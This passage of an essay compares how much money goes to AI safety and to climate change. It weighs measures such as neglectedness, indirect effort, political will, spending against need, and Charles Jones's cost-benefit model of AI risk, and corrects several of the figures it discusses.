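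Some climate work receives far less money than AI safety. In *Climate Stabilization: A Draft ITN Update*, Segall and Margetts (2026) study efforts to keep ice sheets and other natural systems from collapsing, for example by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. They estimate that governance and advocacy for this work receive under $15 million a year. AI safety donors gave about 37 times as much in 2025, a difference of three points in climate's favour on the 80,000 Hours scale. Segall and Margetts manage a nonprofit in this field and acknowledge that they are biased towards their own conclusion.

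Segall and Margetts compare the $15 million with trillions of dollars in expected damage. However, advocacy can prevent that damage only if the technology works and governments agree to use it, which by Segall and Margetts's estimate would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Their measures of scale and neglectedness therefore cover different problems, an error Lizka calls mismatched boundaries. The proposal is also a real example of the costly safety method, because success would turn a tiny budget into a very large one.

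Defining a problem more broadly can make extra spending on it look more effective than it is. In Lizka's example, a charity that vaccinates 100 people redefines its cause to include 100,000 more in a war zone whom it can't reach. The cause is now about 1,000 times as important and still neglected. An analyst who assumes that tractability never differs by more than a factor of 100 would then rate the charity's work at least ten times better, although the next dollar would vaccinate the same people.

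### Counting indirect effort

People often make progress on a problem while working on something else, which 80,000 Hours calls indirect effort. For example, most progress on ageing has probably come from general biomedical research.

80,000 Hours usually leaves indirect effort out of its neglectedness score because it is hard to measure, and corrects for this in the tractability score. The correction works because the value of the next dollar is:

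good done by 1% more spending ÷ 1% of current spending

Suppose a field has 10 units of direct effort and 90 units of equally useful indirect effort, so that the benefit is k ln(100). Raising direct effort by 1% adds 0.1 units and produces a benefit of about 0.001k, or k/100 per unit. Raising all effort by 1% adds 1 unit and produces about 0.01k, which is also k/100 per unit.

Any basis of comparison therefore gives the right answer if tractability is estimated on the same basis. The dispute over which spending figure to use matters because people rarely estimate tractability that carefully. If they assume that two problems are equally tractable, the choice of figure determines which one ranks higher.

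Indirect effort could be very large in AI, because programmers spend their working lives trying to make code do what they want, whether or not their job titles mention safety. In the discussion of Linsefors and Dawn's post, a forum user called Arepo pointed out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had operating expenses of $203 billion in 2022. Arepo argued that all of this could count as AI safety spending, since the company wants to avoid ending the world.

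Carl Shulman, who has written on how governments should value catastrophic risks, replied that Google DeepMind's technical safety team had only "a few handfuls of people". He put total AI safety spending at a few hundred million dollars a year.

They were partly arguing about how much a dollar of ordinary programming is worth for safety. Suppose direct spending was $0.3 billion:

| Value of an Alphabet dollar, compared with a safety dollar | Effective spending | Value of the next safety dollar, compared with ignoring Alphabet |
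|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.3 billion | 100% |
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | 60% |
| 1% | $2.3 billion | 13% |
| 100% | $203.3 billion | 0.1% |

The last row is hard to believe, because much of Alphabet's money pays for things like advertising sales and data centres. But even a weight of 1% would make the next safety dollar almost eight times less valuable. The weight could also be negative, since Alphabet builds the more capable systems that create the risk. A critic who counts ordinary programming should also count ordinary engineering that saves fuel, which would greatly increase the climate figure.

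### When political will is the bottleneck

Research budgets matter less if people already know what to do and aren't doing it. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren suspects this is true of both climate change and AI risk. Dahlgren quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who once thought preventing misaligned AI would take a fundamental insight but now thinks about 40 measures, none of them apparently very hard, would remove much of the problem.

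If Dahlgren is right, the critics are comparing spending on the wrong activity. The next dollar should then go to persuading governments and companies, so the relevant figure is how much each problem receives for advocacy. Carrying out those 40 measures would be mostly deployment, so spending on AI safety would look more like spending on climate change as the advocacy succeeded.

The evidence for AI is thin, because one researcher's impression doesn't show that the measures would work on much more capable systems. Political will also depends on research. Governments find it easier to require clean power when solar panels are cheap, and AI companies will object less to a cheap misuse filter than to an expensive one. Research can therefore be worth funding even when politics is the main obstacle, because it reduces the political will a solution needs.

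### Three people who need different figures

A donor who funds research should count all the research on the same question, whoever pays for it. A better battery is equally useful whether a foundation, a government or a carmaker funded it, so counting only donors' spending would leave out most of the relevant research. The donor should then ask who would use the result. Buyers already want better batteries, but a new AI safety method is only useful if companies are willing to adopt it.

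A government can fund both research and deployment, so it needs to compare the value of the next dollar spent on each. In the complements case, the next research dollar is worth *a* × benefit / R and the next deployment dollar is worth 0.5 × benefit / D. If *a* is 0.1, R is 10 and D is 90, the next research dollar is worth 1.8 times as much as the next deployment dollar, and the government should move money into research until it makes up about 17% of the budget. The original 10% would be right only if *a* were about 0.056. The split that maximises the benefit therefore depends on how well each activity works, which can't be determined from the budgets alone.

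For climate change, the relevant budgets are about $43 billion for public low-emissions research and $180 billion to $260 billion for deployment subsidies. Under the same model, that split is right if 1% more research does between a sixth and a quarter as much good as 1% more subsidy. This range is rough because the subsidy figure covers only ten countries. Using the $2 trillion instead would lower the fraction to about a fiftieth, but most of that money belongs to households, companies and banks, so a government can't simply move it into research.

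People choosing a career need to look more broadly and further ahead. In the same forum discussion, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours recommends that people who want to do good soon multiply how pressing a problem is by how effective the solution is and how well the work suits them. For longer plans, Todd thinks specific solutions are often too narrow to aim at, because the best ones change. A person can aim at a broad problem for 5, 10 or even 20 years.

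Today's budget is a poor guide over that period, especially for AI safety. If the $1.8 billion that donors expect to give in 2026 grew by 30% a year (an invented rate), it would reach about $25 billion by 2036. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else changes, an extra dollar in 2036 would do about a fourteenth as much good as one in 2026.

Which spending figure is more useful also depends on a person's skills. An electrician can help deploy climate technology today, while AI safety has few comparable jobs. A comparison of research budgets leaves out the climate jobs that an electrician could do.

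### Spending compared with need

Another approach, suggested by Hare Robertson, is to ask what share of the necessary money a problem receives. Abraham and colleagues compiled estimates of the investment required to limit warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century. The lowest, which they describe as a lower bound and not a target, is $6.2 trillion a year for 2031 to 2035, and the average is $9 trillion. Spending on cutting emissions was $1.9 trillion in 2024, or 31% of the lowest estimate and 21% of the average.

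By this measure, climate change is badly underfunded despite its large budget. If spending keeps growing at its average rate since 2019, about 15% a year, it would reach $6.2 trillion in 2033. At 7% a year, it would take about ten years longer. At 2.5%, the growth rate Abraham and colleagues estimate for all climate finance in 2025, it would take until the 2070s.

A shortfall measured in dollars can shrink without anyone spending more when clean equipment gets cheaper. If the equipment counted in the $6.2 trillion fell in price by 20%, the same work would cost about $5 trillion.

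Comparing spending with need is also a poor guide to marginal return. A problem with 1% of the money it needs might have no useful way to spend more, while one with 90% might be a single inexpensive purchase away from a solution. The climate estimate also has no counterpart for AI, because nobody can estimate the cost of deploying a method that hasn't been found. The measure therefore can't rank the two problems, but it does show that $2 trillion isn't necessarily enough just because it is a large number.

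### Spending compared with the risk it removes

The economist Charles Jones takes a different approach, which doesn't require anyone to know the cost of a complete solution. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a person who must get through a dangerous period of about ten years. The person can give up some income to lower the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe at the end of it. Spending is at the right level when the last dollar costs as much enjoyment as the extra chance of survival is worth, which leads to:

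share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, and Jones considers a value of at least 0.01 plausible. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000. If the risk is 1%, multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so the United States should spend at least 1.8% of its national income on reducing the risk.

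In the full model, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The baseline assumes that half of the 1% risk is avoidable and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of national income every year.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, because in those the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These figures exclude any value placed on future generations.

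The baseline level of spending would cost more than its benefit is worth. Average income is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each American about $134,000. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones seems to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what people give up. Counting all ten years of cost lowers the simple version's result from 1.8% to about 0.18%, and the baseline result from 15.8% to zero.

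The bigger weakness is that Jones has no data on effectiveness. If AI safety spending rises by 1%, or $18 million, from $1.8 billion, the simple version's effectiveness of 0.01 implies that the extra money removes a one-in-a-million risk to 340 million Americans, which is worth $3.4 billion. Under the full model's baseline assumption, the extra money is worth about $7 million, less than it cost. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 400, so whether the extra spending looks worthwhile depends on the assumed effectiveness. Both estimates also assume that the money does no harm, though some safety research may help companies build more capable systems.

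Some readers have taken the result too literally. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), concludes that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much as the world did in 2024. The calculation uses a world total of just over $100 million, although Coefficient Giving alone gave $168 million that year. The lower recommendation, $290 billion, is about 160 times the $1.8 billion for 2026. The corrected 0.18% of national income is about $52 billion, or 29 times the 2026 figure.

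A reader of the same post objected that some global health charities can save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life in the model. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones wants to persuade governments, which already use such values when they decide on safety rules. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it means donors can't use the result to choose between causes. Shulman and Thornley also address governments in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, arguing that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

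Jones notes that the same model could apply to climate change. However, it covers only the risk of extinction, and if that risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best level of spending is zero. Segall and Margetts cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the existential risk from climate change is about 0.1%. A government that relied on this model would ignore floods, heatwaves and failed harvests, which are the main reasons to spend money on climate change.

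Shulman compared the two problems more broadly in the exchange with Arepo, citing an estimate of 83 million excess deaths from climate change by 2100 if emissions stay on their baseline path. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and Shulman thinks the real chance is higher. If the two problems are about equally large and equally tractable, the next dollar does more good in AI safety on almost any comparison of spending, but the spending figures can't show whether the problems are equally tractable.
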